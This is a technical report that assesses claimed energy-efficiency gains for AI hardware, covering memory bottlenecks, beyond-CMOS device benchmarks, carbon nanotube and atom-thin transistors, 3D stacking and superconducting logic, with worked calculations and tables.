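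*TokenPowerBench* (2025) presents a tool for measuring the energy that language models use when they answer requests. The tool combines readings from graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI accelerators), central processors and memory with the power draw of the whole server. GPUs typically account for over 60 per cent of the energy and fans for a few per cent. If the GPU share were exactly 60 per cent, replacing the GPUs with ones that used no energy would make the server only 2.5 times as energy-efficient.

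A new transistor would cut only part of the GPU's 60 per cent share of the server's energy, because that share also includes the GPU's wiring and memory. Mamaluy and colleagues cite estimates that devices and the wires between them each account for up to about half of the energy in digital CMOS systems. If transistors used half of the GPU's energy, they would use 30 per cent of the server's, and making them 1000 times as efficient would make the server 1.4 times as efficient. This rough calculation is too pessimistic for a device that works at a lower voltage, because charging the wires would also take less energy.

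Mamaluy and colleagues are more hopeful about a specialised accelerator for matrix multiplication, which they think could possibly deliver a 100-fold gain. Matrix products account for most of a language model's operations, but not necessarily for the same share of its energy. For a 100-fold system gain, the accelerator would have to take over work that now uses more than 99 per cent of the machine's energy, including nearly all of the data fetching. Mamaluy and colleagues want claims about devices to be tested with wires and real workloads included, and the energy to be measured at the wall plug.

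A device's energy savings also depend on running time, because hardware draws static power whether or not it is doing anything useful. *TokenJoule* (2026), which models the energy of training and running language models, adds the energy of every operation, memory access and transfer to static power multiplied by running time. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) explains that a GPU keeps drawing static power while it waits for memory, the network or the central processor. A device that uses less energy per operation can therefore use more energy overall if it is slow. For example, if a job uses 60 joules for activity and 40 joules of static energy, a device that cut the activity energy tenfold but tripled the running time would raise the total from 100 joules to 126, with 6 for activity and 120 of static energy.

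Cooling and power conversion add energy use in proportion to the computers' own. As long as that proportion holds, a tenfold cut in the computers' energy also cuts the total tenfold. Only equipment that draws the same power regardless of load keeps using as much energy as before. Devices that need refrigeration, however, increase the cooling energy required for each unit of energy the computers use.

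### The memory bottleneck

Memory is often the largest part of the remainder. Processor speed has grown much faster than memory speed, and engineers call the resulting bottleneck the memory wall. Fetching data from memory takes energy as well as time, and the total of each depends on how often a chip uses each number it fetches.

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates a GPU's energy use by adding the energy of arithmetic to the energy of moving bits to and from the memory stacks beside the processor. Based on the previous section's figures, reading an 8-bit weight from external memory takes 20 picojoules per operation when the read serves a single request. Requests that share a read split that energy. The table assumes that the chip itself uses about 0.2 picojoules per 8-bit operation.

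| Requests sharing each read | Read energy per operation | Share of energy used by the chip itself | System gain if the chip improves 1000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 picojoules | 1% | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.2 picojoules | 50% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 picojoules | 91% | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 picojoules | 99% | 92 |

The same invention therefore helps a very busy service a great deal, while a single user gains almost nothing. The service would still gain less than the table suggests, because a language model also stores a separate record of each user's text, which must be read separately for each request.

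One remedy is to keep the weights on the chip, but Yousefzadeh, Sohail and Varbanescu (2025) argue in *Memory Wall is not gone* that this only moves the problem. They studied digital neuromorphic chips, which spread small blocks of memory among many simple processors. They report that in modern AI accelerators, fetching an 8-bit weight from on-chip memory outside the processor core often takes more than ten times the energy of a multiply-accumulate operation. In recent neuromorphic chips, memory fills over 80 per cent of the area and uses most of the power.

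The memories that take the least energy to read need the most space. On a 22 nm process, small register files use less than 5 femtojoules and take up more than 2 square micrometres per bit. The energy for SRAM, the standard on-chip memory, rises from about 5 to 80 femtojoules per bit as a block grows from a thousand bits to a million, because the wires get longer. Magnetic memory (MRAM) can fit a bit into less than 0.1 square micrometres, but a read takes thousands of femtojoules and a write takes 20 to 30 times more.

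A model with a billion 8-bit weights is small by current standards, but storing those weights in register files would take at least 160 square centimetres, or about 20 chips the size of an H100. Magnetic memory could hold them on one such chip, but reads would be much less efficient.

Spreading memory around also leaves much of it unused, because the blocks come in fixed sizes that rarely match a network's layers. Yousefzadeh and colleagues cite Intel's Loihi, which needed 16 chips and 4 billion bits of memory to run a network with 36 million bits of weights, so less than 1 per cent of the memory held weights.

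Computing inside the memory would avoid many of the fetches. In Amdahl's law, this would increase *f*, the share of energy that the new device covers, as well as *g*. Purdue University's *Rethinking AI hardware to meet growing energy demands* (2026) describes a paper led by Kaushik Roy that recommends this approach for AI. According to Yousefzadeh and colleagues, the savings are limited because ordinary circuits around the memory array still have to add its partial results to the running totals, and because a network that doesn't fit the array's fixed dimensions needs padding or duplicate weights.

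### Testing new switches on paper

Researchers can calculate how a standard circuit made of new switches would perform before anyone builds a computer from them. The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, an industry-backed programme to find successors to CMOS, began doing this in 2010 in a round led by Kerry Bernstein. The numbers for each device came directly from the groups researching it, and these groups' assumptions sometimes differed widely.

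In *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking* (2013), Intel researchers Nikonov and Young then used one method to compare 13 candidate devices with two kinds of silicon transistor. They calculated each device's switching time and energy from its physical properties, added short wires, and assembled the same three circuits: an inverter driving four others, a NAND gate and a 32-bit adder. They published their code so that others could change the assumptions.

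The table shows some of their results for the adder. The last column is the energy-delay product relative to ordinary high-performance CMOS, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

| Switch | Energy (femtojoules) | Delay (picoseconds) | Energy × delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-performance CMOS | 2.48 | 84 | 1 |
| CMOS at 0.3 volts | 0.42 | 31,331 | 63 |
| Tunnel transistor, one semiconductor | 0.15 | 1,378 | 1.0 |
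| Tunnel transistor, two semiconductors | 0.59 | 138 | 0.39 |
| Tunnel transistor, graphene ribbon | 0.23 | 331 | 0.37 |
| Spin-wave device | 0.26 | 12,084 | 15 |
| Magnetic majority gate | 0.40 | 38,094 | 73 |

Six of the 13 candidates used less energy than high-performance CMOS: the three tunnel transistors and three magnetic devices. None was faster. The largest energy saving was about 17-fold, in a tunnel transistor that was also about 16 times slower. The magnetic devices' main weakness was speed, because a magnet takes a long time to reverse. Ordinary silicon at 0.3 volts was close to the magnetic majority gate in both energy and speed, so running silicon very slowly provides much of what the gate offers.

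Nikonov and Young also calculated how many additions each technology could complete per second on a square centimetre of chip that gives off at most 10 watts. Only the two-semiconductor tunnel transistor beat high-performance CMOS, by a factor of 2.1. That result depends on the 10-watt limit, which they describe as somewhat arbitrary. At full speed the CMOS adders would give off 46.5 watts, and if the cooling could handle that, they would complete 2.2 times as many additions as the tunnel transistors. An H100 gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre, although that figure covers the whole chip and the benchmark counts only the adders.

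Such a study can show which devices aren't worth pursuing even if everything goes well, and what holds each one back, but not whether a device will work. Nikonov and Young assumed that every device would behave as intended and made optimistic assumptions about materials and manufacturing. They estimated an energy and a delay for the BisFET, as they did for the other devices, though it relies on charges in two sheets of graphene pairing up and condensing into a single quantum state. The source its inventors relied on predicted that this would happen above room temperature, but a later calculation put the limit far below 1 kelvin.

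The benchmark's absolute numbers are also much less reliable than its comparisons. Nikonov and Young expected their estimates to be accurate to within a factor of two at best, and they left out leakage, long wires and the circuits that distribute the clock signal. Their silicon baseline was an industry forecast for 2018, the year 7 nm chips reached the market. An 8-bit addition on a real 7 nm chip uses about 7 femtojoules, so a 32-bit addition should use roughly 28 femtojoules, or 11 times the benchmark's 2.48 femtojoules.

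Benchmark results can change a lot without anyone building a device. In a later round, *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (Pan and Naeemi, 2017) found that several tunnel transistors had improved considerably because of new simulations and design changes. A graphene switch got much worse because a more realistic model cut its on/off current ratio tenfold. Pan and Naeemi also dropped seven devices, citing poor performance and a lack of research activity. Three of the seven had beaten CMOS on energy in 2013, including the graphene-ribbon tunnel transistor, which then had the best energy-delay product in the table.

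As before, few devices beat CMOS on energy-delay product in ordinary logic. But Pan and Naeemi found two ways to make better use of slow devices. One was deep pipelining, in which a circuit starts new additions before earlier ones have finished. Under the same 10-watt limit, this gave most of the electronic candidates and three magnetic ones higher throughput than high-performance CMOS.

The other was to give the devices a different task. Pan and Naeemi simulated cellular neural networks, grids of simple units that each connect to their neighbours, and had them recall stored patterns from noisy inputs. The magnetic devices could beat CMOS at this task because a single magnet can add up a unit's inputs, whereas the electronic versions need an amplifier for every unit and every connection. This is encouraging for AI, but the networks had 4-bit weights and about 30 connections per unit, compared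 with thousands in a layer of a language model. Nikonov and Young later extended their own method to several types of neural network, including spiking and oscillator networks, in *Benchmarking Physical Performance of Neural Inference Circuits* (2019).

### How EES2 rated 55 technologies

Of the 55 technologies in the EES2 roadmap, 19 are in packaging (such as stacked chips, cooling materials and optical links), 16 in circuits and memories, 12 in materials and devices, and 8 in algorithms and software. A chart plots each technology's expected efficiency gain, on a scale from 1 to 10,000, against the number of years until a prototype works in realistic conditions.

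Kaarsberg and Shankar want portfolios of technologies that are 10, 100 and even 1,000 times more efficient than what they replace. They look to quantum and nature-inspired devices for widespread gains of 100- to 1,000-fold. The pledge's milestones are efficiency gains of at least 10-fold in 7 years, 100-fold in 14 and 1,000-fold in 20.

Transistors made from atom-thin materials are at the low end of the scale, with a gain of about 1.2-fold. An evaluation by imec found that they had 18 per cent less capacitance and 22 per cent more current than silicon transistors at the 2 nm generation. The 1.2-fold figure is based only on the lower capacitance. Using the extra current to run at a lower voltage could increase the gain, but these figures give no reason to expect one of 100-fold.

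Members of the working groups first estimated the ratings, then refined them using published research. Kaarsberg and Shankar call the estimates approximate and say that most of them showed a need for deeper analysis. Members chose their own groups, and some had a commercial interest in the outcome. For example, the circuits list includes "Metis SRAM", and Azeez Bhavnagarwala of Metis Microsystems co-chaired the group that drew up the list.

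The ratings also cannot be multiplied together. Each is for a specific application and has its own baseline, so a new memory may appear once against flash storage and again against working memory. Some entries overlap, such as a type of stacked memory that is on both the circuits list and the packaging list. Most importantly, a rating measures the gain only in the part that the technology replaces. Kaarsberg and Shankar expect none of the 55 to reach the goal alone, and they call for a model of the complete system to show how much of each improvement would reach the whole computer.

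Kaarsberg and Shankar expect the planned EES2 test centre to verify "orders of magnitude" improvements from hardware such as tunnel transistors and neuromorphic chips. In the 2013 benchmark, tunnel transistors cut an adder's energy use by a factor of 4 to 17. If logic used half of a system's energy and nothing else changed, even the 17-fold saving would cut the whole system's energy use by a factor of only 1.9.

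### Checking a claimed gain

Six questions help establish what a claimed gain would mean for a working AI system. The last column gives the answers for the two-semiconductor tunnel transistor, which used 4.2 times less energy than CMOS in the 2013 benchmark.

| Question | Why it matters | Tunnel transistor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the gain apply to a device, a chip or a system? | The untouched remainder limits the overall gain. | One circuit |
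| Did someone measure it or simulate it? | A simulation may assume that the device works. | Calculated from simulated devices |
| What are the number format and the accuracy? | Going from 64 bits to 8 saves about 64-fold without a new device, but it may make answers worse. | 32-bit integers, exact |
| How large was the task? | A small network can fit in on-chip memory and avoid expensive reads. | One addition |
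| How fast did it run? | Silicon also saves energy when it runs slowly. | 1.6 times slower than CMOS |
| Is the baseline a current chip? | An old or general-purpose chip makes any newcomer look better. | A 2011 forecast for 2018 |

Even a current baseline goes out of date while a technology is in development. Suppose a device is ten times more efficient than today's chips but takes ten years to reach the market. If silicon doubles its efficiency every six and a half years, the pace of IBM's recent transistors, the advantage shrinks to 3.4 times. If silicon doubled its efficiency every two years, the EES2 pace, it would be about three times more efficient than the new device when the device went on sale.

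## Prototypes of new digital logic

Laboratories have built working processors from carbon nanotubes and from semiconductors three atoms thick, and a commercial fab has stacked nanotube transistors and memory on top of silicon circuits. All of these machines are small, and most are very slow. A nanotube processor from 2019 has about 14,000 transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion. Processors made from the three-atom-thick semiconductors have run at between 1,000 and 25,000 clock cycles per second, compared with the H100's 1.83 billion. None of the prototypes has been shown to use less energy than a current silicon chip on the same task, so they mostly show how far each technology is from mass production.

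### Carbon nanotube transistors

A carbon nanotube is a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon rolled into a cylinder 1 to 2 nanometres across. In a nanotube transistor, a row of parallel tubes replaces the silicon channel. Vibrating atoms scatter electrons in all directions in silicon, but electrons in a tube can only move forward or back, and the vibrations rarely have enough momentum to turn them round. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (Bharadwaj, Thovelil and colleagues, 2025) reports that electrons in a clean tube travel more than a micrometre on average between collisions, far more than the length of a modern channel, and that they enter the channel about four times as fast as in silicon. Faster electrons carry more current at a given voltage, so a nanotube circuit could run at a lower voltage without becoming slower.

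Making tubes pure enough is difficult. The angle at which the carbon sheet is rolled determines whether a tube is a semiconductor or a metal, and about a third of tubes grown without control are metallic, so a gate can't switch them off. Chemists can separate the two kinds by mixing them into two water-based liquids that don't blend, because each kind collects in a different one. But a few metallic tubes remain. If each transistor contains ten tubes and one tube in 10,000 is metallic, about one transistor in 1,000 will leak, which would be 80 million on a chip with as many transistors as an H100.

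The tubes also have to lie parallel and close together. With good contacts, a single tube carries 15 to 20 microamperes. Bharadwaj and colleagues calculate that matching the current of a silicon transistor takes 50 to 200 tubes per micrometre of width, or one every 5 to 20 nanometres.

Current does not flow easily from palladium, the usual contact metal, into tubes narrower than about 0.8 nanometres. Tubes wider than 1.4 nanometres leak too much when the transistor is off. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore recommend diameters of 0.9 to 1.3 nanometres, but one of the standard growth processes mainly produces tubes of about 0.75 nanometres.

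Real nanotube transistors also switch less sharply than theory allows. The best measured ones need 73 to 94 millivolts on the gate for each tenfold change in current, compared with 65 to 70 for fin-shaped silicon transistors and a theoretical minimum of 60. Electrons move faster in nanotubes, but an on/off ratio of 10,000 currently requires at least 292 millivolts, compared with at least 260 for the silicon transistors.

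Max Shulaker's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the chipmaker Analog Devices developed the 2019 processor. According to Physics World's *Carbon nanotube 16 bit microprocessor takes computing beyond silicon*, it handles 16-bit data, runs standard 32-bit instructions and uses complementary pairs of transistors, as silicon CMOS does. The team designed it with ordinary industry software. Its transistors are about as large as those in 1980s silicon chips.

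The team dealt with metallic tubes partly by designing circuits to avoid the combinations of gates that such tubes disturb most. This was necessary because, in its simulations of a 7 nm generation design, a million gates could reliably distinguish a 0 from a 1 only at a purity of about 99.999999 per cent. A purity of 99.999 per cent was enough to keep the loss in energy-delay product to 5 per cent or less.

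Later nanotube chips have been more specialised rather than larger. Peking University (2024) announced the first nanotube tensor processor, a chip for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. It is a systolic array, a grid of small processors that pass numbers to their neighbours so each number fetched from memory is used several times. Live Science's *Specialist 'carbon nanotube' AI chip built by Chinese scientists* reports that the chip has 3,000 transistors, draws 295 microwatts and achieves 1 trillion operations per watt. If that means operations per second per watt, each operation takes 1 picojoule, about five times what an H100 uses for an 8-bit operation.

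In July 2026 TrendForce reported that a Peking University team had stacked n-type and p-type nanotube transistors, as silicon makers plan to do in the CFET. The team built a five-stage ring oscillator, a standard test of a new logic technology. It is a loop of five inverters that keeps switching by itself and needs only ten transistors.

Exposure to air also shifts the behaviour of nanotube transistors, as does holding a negative gate voltage for long periods, especially when the chip is warm. *Overcoming Ambient Drift and Negative-Bias Temperature Instability in Foundry Carbon Nanotube Transistors* (2024) addresses both problems in devices from a foundry, a fab that makes chips for other companies. Foundry work cited in the paper had reached a spacing of 320 nanometres between gates, compared with 48 in current silicon. Bharadwaj and colleagues still count this instability among the main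 barriers to commercial use, along with purification and unreliable contacts.

### Atom-thin semiconductors

Molybdenum disulfide forms sheets three atoms thick, with a layer of molybdenum between two layers of sulfur. In a channel this thin, every electron is close enough for the gate to control. In a thicker channel, some electrons are far enough from the gate to leak past when the transistor is off, and the leakage gets worse as the channel gets shorter. Atom-thin materials could therefore let transistors shrink below the size at which silicon stops working well.

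Two-dimensional semiconductors aren't especially fast. In the comparison by Bharadwaj and colleagues, electrons enter a molybdenum disulfide channel at about a third of their speed in silicon. This fits the EES2 roadmap's modest estimate of a 1.2-fold efficiency gain. These materials are attractive mainly because they would allow smaller and denser transistors, rather than because each switch would use far less energy.

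The most complex processor made from two-dimensional semiconductors is RV32-WUJI, which a team at Fudan University in Shanghai presented in April 2025. It has 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors on sapphire and handles 32-bit numbers one bit at a time (Semiconductor Today, *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs*, 2025). In a test at 1,000 cycles per second, it added 25 to 1946 and then 53 to the result, drawing 0.43 milliwatts. *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor on two-dimensional semiconductor platform* (Zhang and Li, 2025) reports a delay of 171 microseconds along the chip's longest chain of gates, which limits the clock to just under 6,000 cycles per second.

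At 0.43 milliwatts, the processor uses 0.43 microjoules per clock cycle, about 15 million times the energy of a 32-bit addition on a 7 nm silicon chip. This is a harsh comparison because it is between a whole processor and an adder, and because the WUJI transistors have channels 3 micrometres long. But part of the waste comes from the design, which uses only n-type transistors. An inverter therefore can't switch off its path from supply to ground as a complementary pair does, and it draws current even when nothing changes.

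Silicon fabs fire ions into a transistor's channel to adjust its turn-on voltage. Ions would wreck a channel three atoms thick, so the Fudan team used two gate metals, aluminium and gold, to get transistors with different turn-on voltages.

The yield figures are a better guide to the remaining work than the clock speed. Of the individual transistors, 99.92 per cent worked. A 64-bit register with 1,152 transistors worked only 7 per cent of the time. If faulty transistors were the only problem and occurred at random, the yield would have been

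0.9992¹¹⁵² ≈ 40 per cent,

so other faults, perhaps in the wiring or in how well neighbouring transistors matched, must have mattered too. The Fudan team blames its laboratory's cleanroom and tools, which fall short of industrial standards. Industrial tools would certainly help, but they would have to help enormously. For half of all chips with a billion transistors to work without spare parts, at most one transistor in 1.4 billion could be faulty. At Fudan it was one in 1,250.

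Other teams have improved on parts of the WUJI design. Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *A complementary two-dimensional material-based one instruction set computer*, combined n-type molybdenum disulfide with p-type tungsten diselenide to make complementary logic. Their computer does everything by repeating a single kind of instruction. It ran at up to 25,000 cycles per second on less than 3 volts, and stray capacitance in the circuit limited its speed. Its switching energy was as low as about 100 picojoules, which is still two to three million times that of a modern silicon transistor.

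Electronics For You's *2D Chip Opens New Path for Computing* describes MAGIC-1000, a computer from Nanjing University, Suzhou Laboratory and Huawei with more than 1,400 molybdenum disulfide transistors. It processes four bits at once and keeps its working data on the chip. It has 9,336 transistors per square millimetre, which makes it almost 60 times as dense as WUJI, but an H100 is about 10,000 times as dense as MAGIC-1000. Compound Semiconductor's *2D MoS₂ FPGA integrates 4000 FETs* describes a second Fudan chip, which has about 4,000 transistors and logic that users can reconfigure after manufacture. Its makers report that it resists radiation well, which could give it a market where speed matters less.

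All of these circuits use transistors far larger than those in silicon chips. The 300 mm wafer that imec, ASML and TSMC presented in June 2026 had small transistors but no circuits. Semiconductor Today's 2026 report on the wafer describes channels as short as 28 nanometres and a spacing of 50 nanometres from one gate to the next, close to that of current silicon. Both the n-type and p-type transistors turned off at zero gate voltage, as logic circuits require. The p-type transistors, long the weaker kind, performed nearly as well as the best made in laboratories.

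On that wafer, 94 per cent of the transistors worked. If their faults were independent, 78 per cent of four-transistor NAND gates would work, and practically no thousand-transistor circuits would. No one has yet reported combining good yields with the right transistor dimensions on one wafer. The Fudan team has shown good yields in transistors a hundred times too long, while imec's transistors have the right dimensions but a yield too low for circuits.

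### From the laboratory to pilot lines

Slow growth, impurities and the difficulty of making large single crystals have held back production of the material, according to China's national science foundation, NSFC (2026). The foundation reports that a team led by Xinran Wang and Taotao Li added oxygen to the gases from which the crystals form, which sped up growth, kept impurities out and produced the first 6-inch single-crystal wafers of molybdenum disulfide. Advanced silicon fabs use 12-inch wafers, which have four times the area.

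The move to production has been slower than some announcements suggested. In January 2026, *Shanghai readies launch of innovative 2D chip* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) described a demonstration line for WUJI that was to begin full-scale production by June. On 9 July, the Shanghai company Yuanjiwei, whose chairman Wenzhong Bao co-led work on Fudan's reconfigurable chip, unveiled a pilot line for 8-inch wafers. *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the line covers every step from preparing the material to finishing the chip. Yuanjiwei wants to use it to develop chips equivalent to 5 nm silicon by 2029 without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuit patterns, which US export controls keep from Chinese companies.

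Yuanjiwei is starting from a much more basic process. According to TrendForce's *China's Yuanjiwei Eyes 5nm-Equivalent Chips Without EUV by 2029* (2026), it has released version 0.1 of a design kit for a 500 nm process. A design kit contains the rules and models that engineers need to design a chip for a particular production line. Yuanjiwei aims to match 90 nm silicon by the end of 2026. The silicon industry took about 16 years to get from 90 nm to 5 nm, and Yuanjiwei plans to make the equivalent progress in three. It can reuse much of what the industry learned, but it also has to solve the yield problem at the same time.

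Chuang (2026), in *TSMC, ASML, and Imec target 2D chip mass production in Taiwan*, reports that TSMC, ASML and imec are developing production equipment for atom-thin materials in Taiwan and hope for mass production within five years. These organisations are the best placed to succeed, so their target deserves more weight than a start-up's. Europe has a pilot line for putting graphene and similar materials onto conventional silicon wafers, according to Graphene Flagship's *2D Pilot Line Showcases Next-Gen Semiconductor Integration at SEMICON Europa* (2025).

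Even imec's engineers aren't sure that these devices will continue the old rate of progress. In *CMOS 2.0*, written largely at imec, Brunion, Kunhi Purayil and colleagues (2025) expect the CFET to be the last silicon transistor that can shrink much further. Nanotubes and atom-thin materials could allow further progress, they write, but nobody has proved that either can keep improving power, speed and area together as silicon did. They propose stacking specialised layers instead.

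### Tunnel and ferroelectric switches

Nanotube and atom-thin transistors still need at least 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current. Tunnel transistors and some ferroelectric ones are designed to need less.

In a tunnel transistor, electrons start from an energy band in the source that has a sharp upper edge. They can tunnel into the channel only when the gate brings an empty band there into line with the source band. The sharp edge cuts off the few very energetic electrons that would leak over the barrier in an ordinary transistor, so in principle the current can fall much more steeply as the gate voltage changes.

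The price is a weak current. The chance of tunnelling through a flat barrier of height *U* and width *d* is roughly

*T* ≈ exp(−2*d*√(2*m*(*U* − *E*))/ħ),

where *m* is the electron's effective mass in the material, *E* is its energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. With the values Bharadwaj and colleagues use to illustrate tunnelling in silicon, a mass of 0.19 times that of a free electron and a barrier 0.5 electronvolts above the electron's energy, each extra nanometre of width cuts the flow about 24-fold. Engineers therefore need extremely thin barriers and materials with light electrons, and even then the transistor takes longer to charge the next gate. That is why the tunnel transistors in the 2013 benchmark saved energy but were slower than CMOS. In the laboratory, they have beaten 60 millivolts mostly at currents too small for fast logic.

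The ferroelectric approach changes the gate. The gate voltage needed for a tenfold change in current is

*S* = 60 millivolts × (1 + *C*ᵈ/*C*ᵒˣ),

where *C*ᵈ is the capacitance of the channel's body and *C*ᵒˣ that of the gate insulator. Both are normally positive, so *S* can't be less than 60. In a ferroelectric material, charges inside the crystal shift together between two stable positions. Partway through the shift, adding charge to the layer lowers the voltage across it, which is the behaviour of a negative capacitance. If a ferroelectric layer in the gate could hold that state, the bracket would fall below 1 and a small gate voltage would have the effect of a larger one. Researchers dispute whether real transistors can do this at high speed and without a memory effect that makes the switching voltage depend on what happened before.

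Success would be useful but wouldn't cut switching energy 100-fold. Halving the voltage cuts it by a factor of four, and a 100-fold cut through voltage alone would require running at 0.07 volts instead of 0.7. To keep an on/off ratio of 10,000 at that voltage, the current would have to change tenfold for every 17.5 millivolts over the whole range.

The memory effect that spoils a ferroelectric logic switch is useful in storage, since the charges stay where they are when the power goes off. Zewe (2025), in *New materials could boost the energy efficiency of microelectronics*, reports that engineers at MIT made memory transistors about 20 nanometres in size with a layer of ferroelectric hafnium-zirconium oxide. The transistors switched in 10 nanoseconds, the shortest time the team's instruments could measure, and at a much lower voltage than similar devices. The team can deposit the indium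 oxide channel at about 150 °C, which is low enough to make these devices candidates for building on top of a finished chip.

### Building logic and memory in layers

Fetching numbers from memory can use most of an AI chip's energy. Placing memory directly above the logic, with a very dense set of vertical wires between them, would shorten the distance the numbers travel. Manufacturers already stack finished chips. For example, AMD sells processors with an extra piece of memory bonded on top, which triples the capacity of their largest on-chip cache. Brunion and colleagues report bonding two complete wafers face to face with a record spacing of 400 nanometres between connections, or about six million connections per square millimetre.

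In a monolithic 3D chip, the fab instead builds each layer directly on the one below. It can align the layers as precisely as it aligns any two steps on a single wafer, so the vertical wires can be even finer. But making good silicon transistors requires heat of around 1,000 °C, which would ruin the transistors and metal wires underneath, so the fab has to build the upper layers at temperatures below about 400 °C.

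Several new materials suit stacked chips. Fabs can sort and prepare nanotubes in advance, then spread them on the wafer at low temperature. They can deposit indium oxide directly. Molybdenum disulfide is also an option, but the crystals for WUJI formed in a furnace with a zone at 700 °C, so a stacked chip would need material grown elsewhere and transferred, as imec did on its 300 mm wafer.

Subhasish Mitra and H.-S. Philip Wong at Stanford University have worked on such chips for more than a decade. In December 2014 they presented one with four layers, two of memory between two of nanotube transistors. Stanford University's *Stanford-led Skyscraper-style Chip Design Boosts Electronic Performance by Factor of a Thousand* (2015) announced the results of their N3XT design study. The boost in the headline came entirely from simulations, in which the stacked design ran demanding industrial software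 a thousand times more efficiently than conventional machines.

That work led to a chip that Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pennsylvania presented in December 2025. SkyWater Technology made it at its commercial foundry in Minnesota. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) describes a bottom layer of silicon CMOS, on top of which the foundry added nanotube transistors and resistive memory at no more than 415 °C. Each memory cell stores a bit as a high or low resistance. The amplifiers that read the memory sit within the stack instead of taking up room beside it, so the chip can have more of them and read more cells at once.

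Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025) and the Carnegie Mellon abstract between them contain three quite different gains:

| Gain | What improves | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4-fold | Memory read rate and computing throughput, at the same latency and chip area | Tests of the prototype |
| Up to 12-fold | Performance on AI workloads, some derived from Meta's LLaMA language model | Simulations of chips with more layers |
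| 100- to 1000-fold | Energy-delay product | Projection for future designs |

The fourfold gain is in throughput, compared with a flat chip that has the same kind of memory and silicon transistors of the same generation, 90 to 130 nm. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of stacking, but it doesn't mean the prototype is four times better than a current AI accelerator, whose transistors are more than fifteen years newer. Neither university published a measured energy saving alongside the gain. Stanford's summary that the chip beats flat ones "by roughly an order of magnitude" combines results from hardware tests and simulations.

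The gain comes from where the transistors are and owes very little to the nanotubes' performance as switches. According to Carnegie Mellon, a memory cell with a nanotube transistor performs about as well as the same cell with a silicon transistor. Nanotubes matter because a fab can put them on top of an existing layer without destroying it.

Whether the projected 100- to 1000-fold gain is plausible depends mostly on the workload. The accelerator in the earlier example uses 0.2 picojoules for an 8-bit operation and, when serving a single request, 20 picojoules to fetch the weight from external memory. If stacking cut the fetch energy 100-fold, the total would fall from 20.2 to 0.4 picojoules, a 50-fold saving. Such a chip also spends most of its time waiting for memory, so faster memory could shorten the run by a similar factor, and the energy-delay product would improve by much more than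 100-fold. But if 1,000 requests share each fetch, the total falls only from 0.22 to 0.2 picojoules, or about 9 per cent. The large gains also assume that the whole model fits inside the stack.

Less ambitious designs have produced much smaller gains. *A New Dataflow Implementation to Improve Energy Efficiency* (2024) uses simulation to compare a stacked systolic array with a flat one on neural networks for small devices. Stacking improved the energy-delay product by up to 40 per cent. When the simulated chip had to stay below 75 °C, the improvement fell to 29 per cent, because heat from the lower layers has to escape through the upper ones. A large AI accelerator gives off far more heat than a small device, so cooling would probably limit the number of active layers well before manufacturing did.

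*200 mm Wafer-Scale Monolithic 3D Integration of Atomic Layer-Deposited Oxide Semiconductors* (2026) describes a four-layer stack of indium oxide transistors, including ferroelectric ones for memory, across whole 200 mm wafers. Its design for a language-model accelerator outperformed flat designs in system-level evaluations. According to the paper, larger hardware demonstrations are needed to confirm those projections, and engineers can't predict heat flow and interference between layers from the behavior of flat circuits.

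### Superconducting logic

A superconductor carries current without resistance when it is cold enough. A current started in a superconducting loop keeps flowing, and the magnetic flux through the loop can only take whole-number multiples of one quantum,

Φ₀ = *h*/2*e* = 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds,

where *h* is Planck's constant and *e* the charge of an electron. Superconducting logic uses these flux quanta as bits.

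The switch in superconducting single-flux-quantum logic is the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by an insulator about a nanometre thick. Pairs of electrons tunnel through the insulator with no voltage, up to a critical current. Above that current, a brief voltage pulse appears and one flux quantum, Φ₀, crosses the junction. The area of the pulse is always Φ₀, so a pulse one millivolt high lasts about two picoseconds. A pulse that arrives during a clock cycle stands for 1 and no pulse stands for 0. Gates store arriving quanta in small loops until the clock releases them.

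Such short pulses let simple circuits run at tens of billions of cycles per second, roughly ten times the clock rate of silicon processors. Superconducting wires also carry the pulses with almost no loss, whereas CMOS circuits have to charge every wire. For tasks in which each step depends on the one before, such as generating text, the speed might be more valuable than the energy saving.

One switching event uses about *I*Φ₀ of energy, where *I* is the critical current and Φ₀ is the magnetic flux quantum. At a typical critical current of 100 microamperes, this is 0.2 attojoules, 150 to 250 times less than a present-day transistor uses. The energy needed for refrigeration cancels most of that saving.

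Large helium plants, such as those at particle accelerators, reach about 30 per cent of the efficiency of an ideal refrigerator, which uses 74 watts to remove one watt of heat at 4 kelvin. They therefore use roughly 250 watts of electricity (74/0.3) for each watt removed. Small laboratory coolers often reach only about 1 per cent and need several thousand watts. With cooling at 250 watts per watt included, the energy to switch a junction once rises from 0.2 to 50 attojoules, the same as for a silicon transistor.

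The comparison improves when it includes wires. The multiplier described earlier has 120 gates and adders, so a reasonable guess for an 8-bit MAC is 1,000 junction switches, which would use a total of 0.2 femtojoules at cryogenic temperature. An H100 uses about 0.4 picojoules per MAC, counting each MAC as two operations.

| Refrigerator | Watts needed to remove one watt | Energy per MAC, cooling included | Gain over an H100 |
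| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 74 | 15 femtojoules | 27-fold |
| 30% of ideal | 247 | 50 femtojoules | 8-fold |
| 10% of ideal | 740 | 148 femtojoules | 2.7-fold |
| 1% of ideal | 7,400 | 1,480 femtojoules | none: nearly four times worse |

The superconducting circuit's energy gain over the H100 is 2,000-fold before cooling and 8-fold with a large, efficient refrigerator. Even 8-fold overstates the gain, because the H100's figure covers the whole chip, while the superconducting circuit's covers only the arithmetic. A net gain of 100-fold would require either a MAC with about 80 junction switches, which is fewer than the multiplier has gates, or much less energy per switch.

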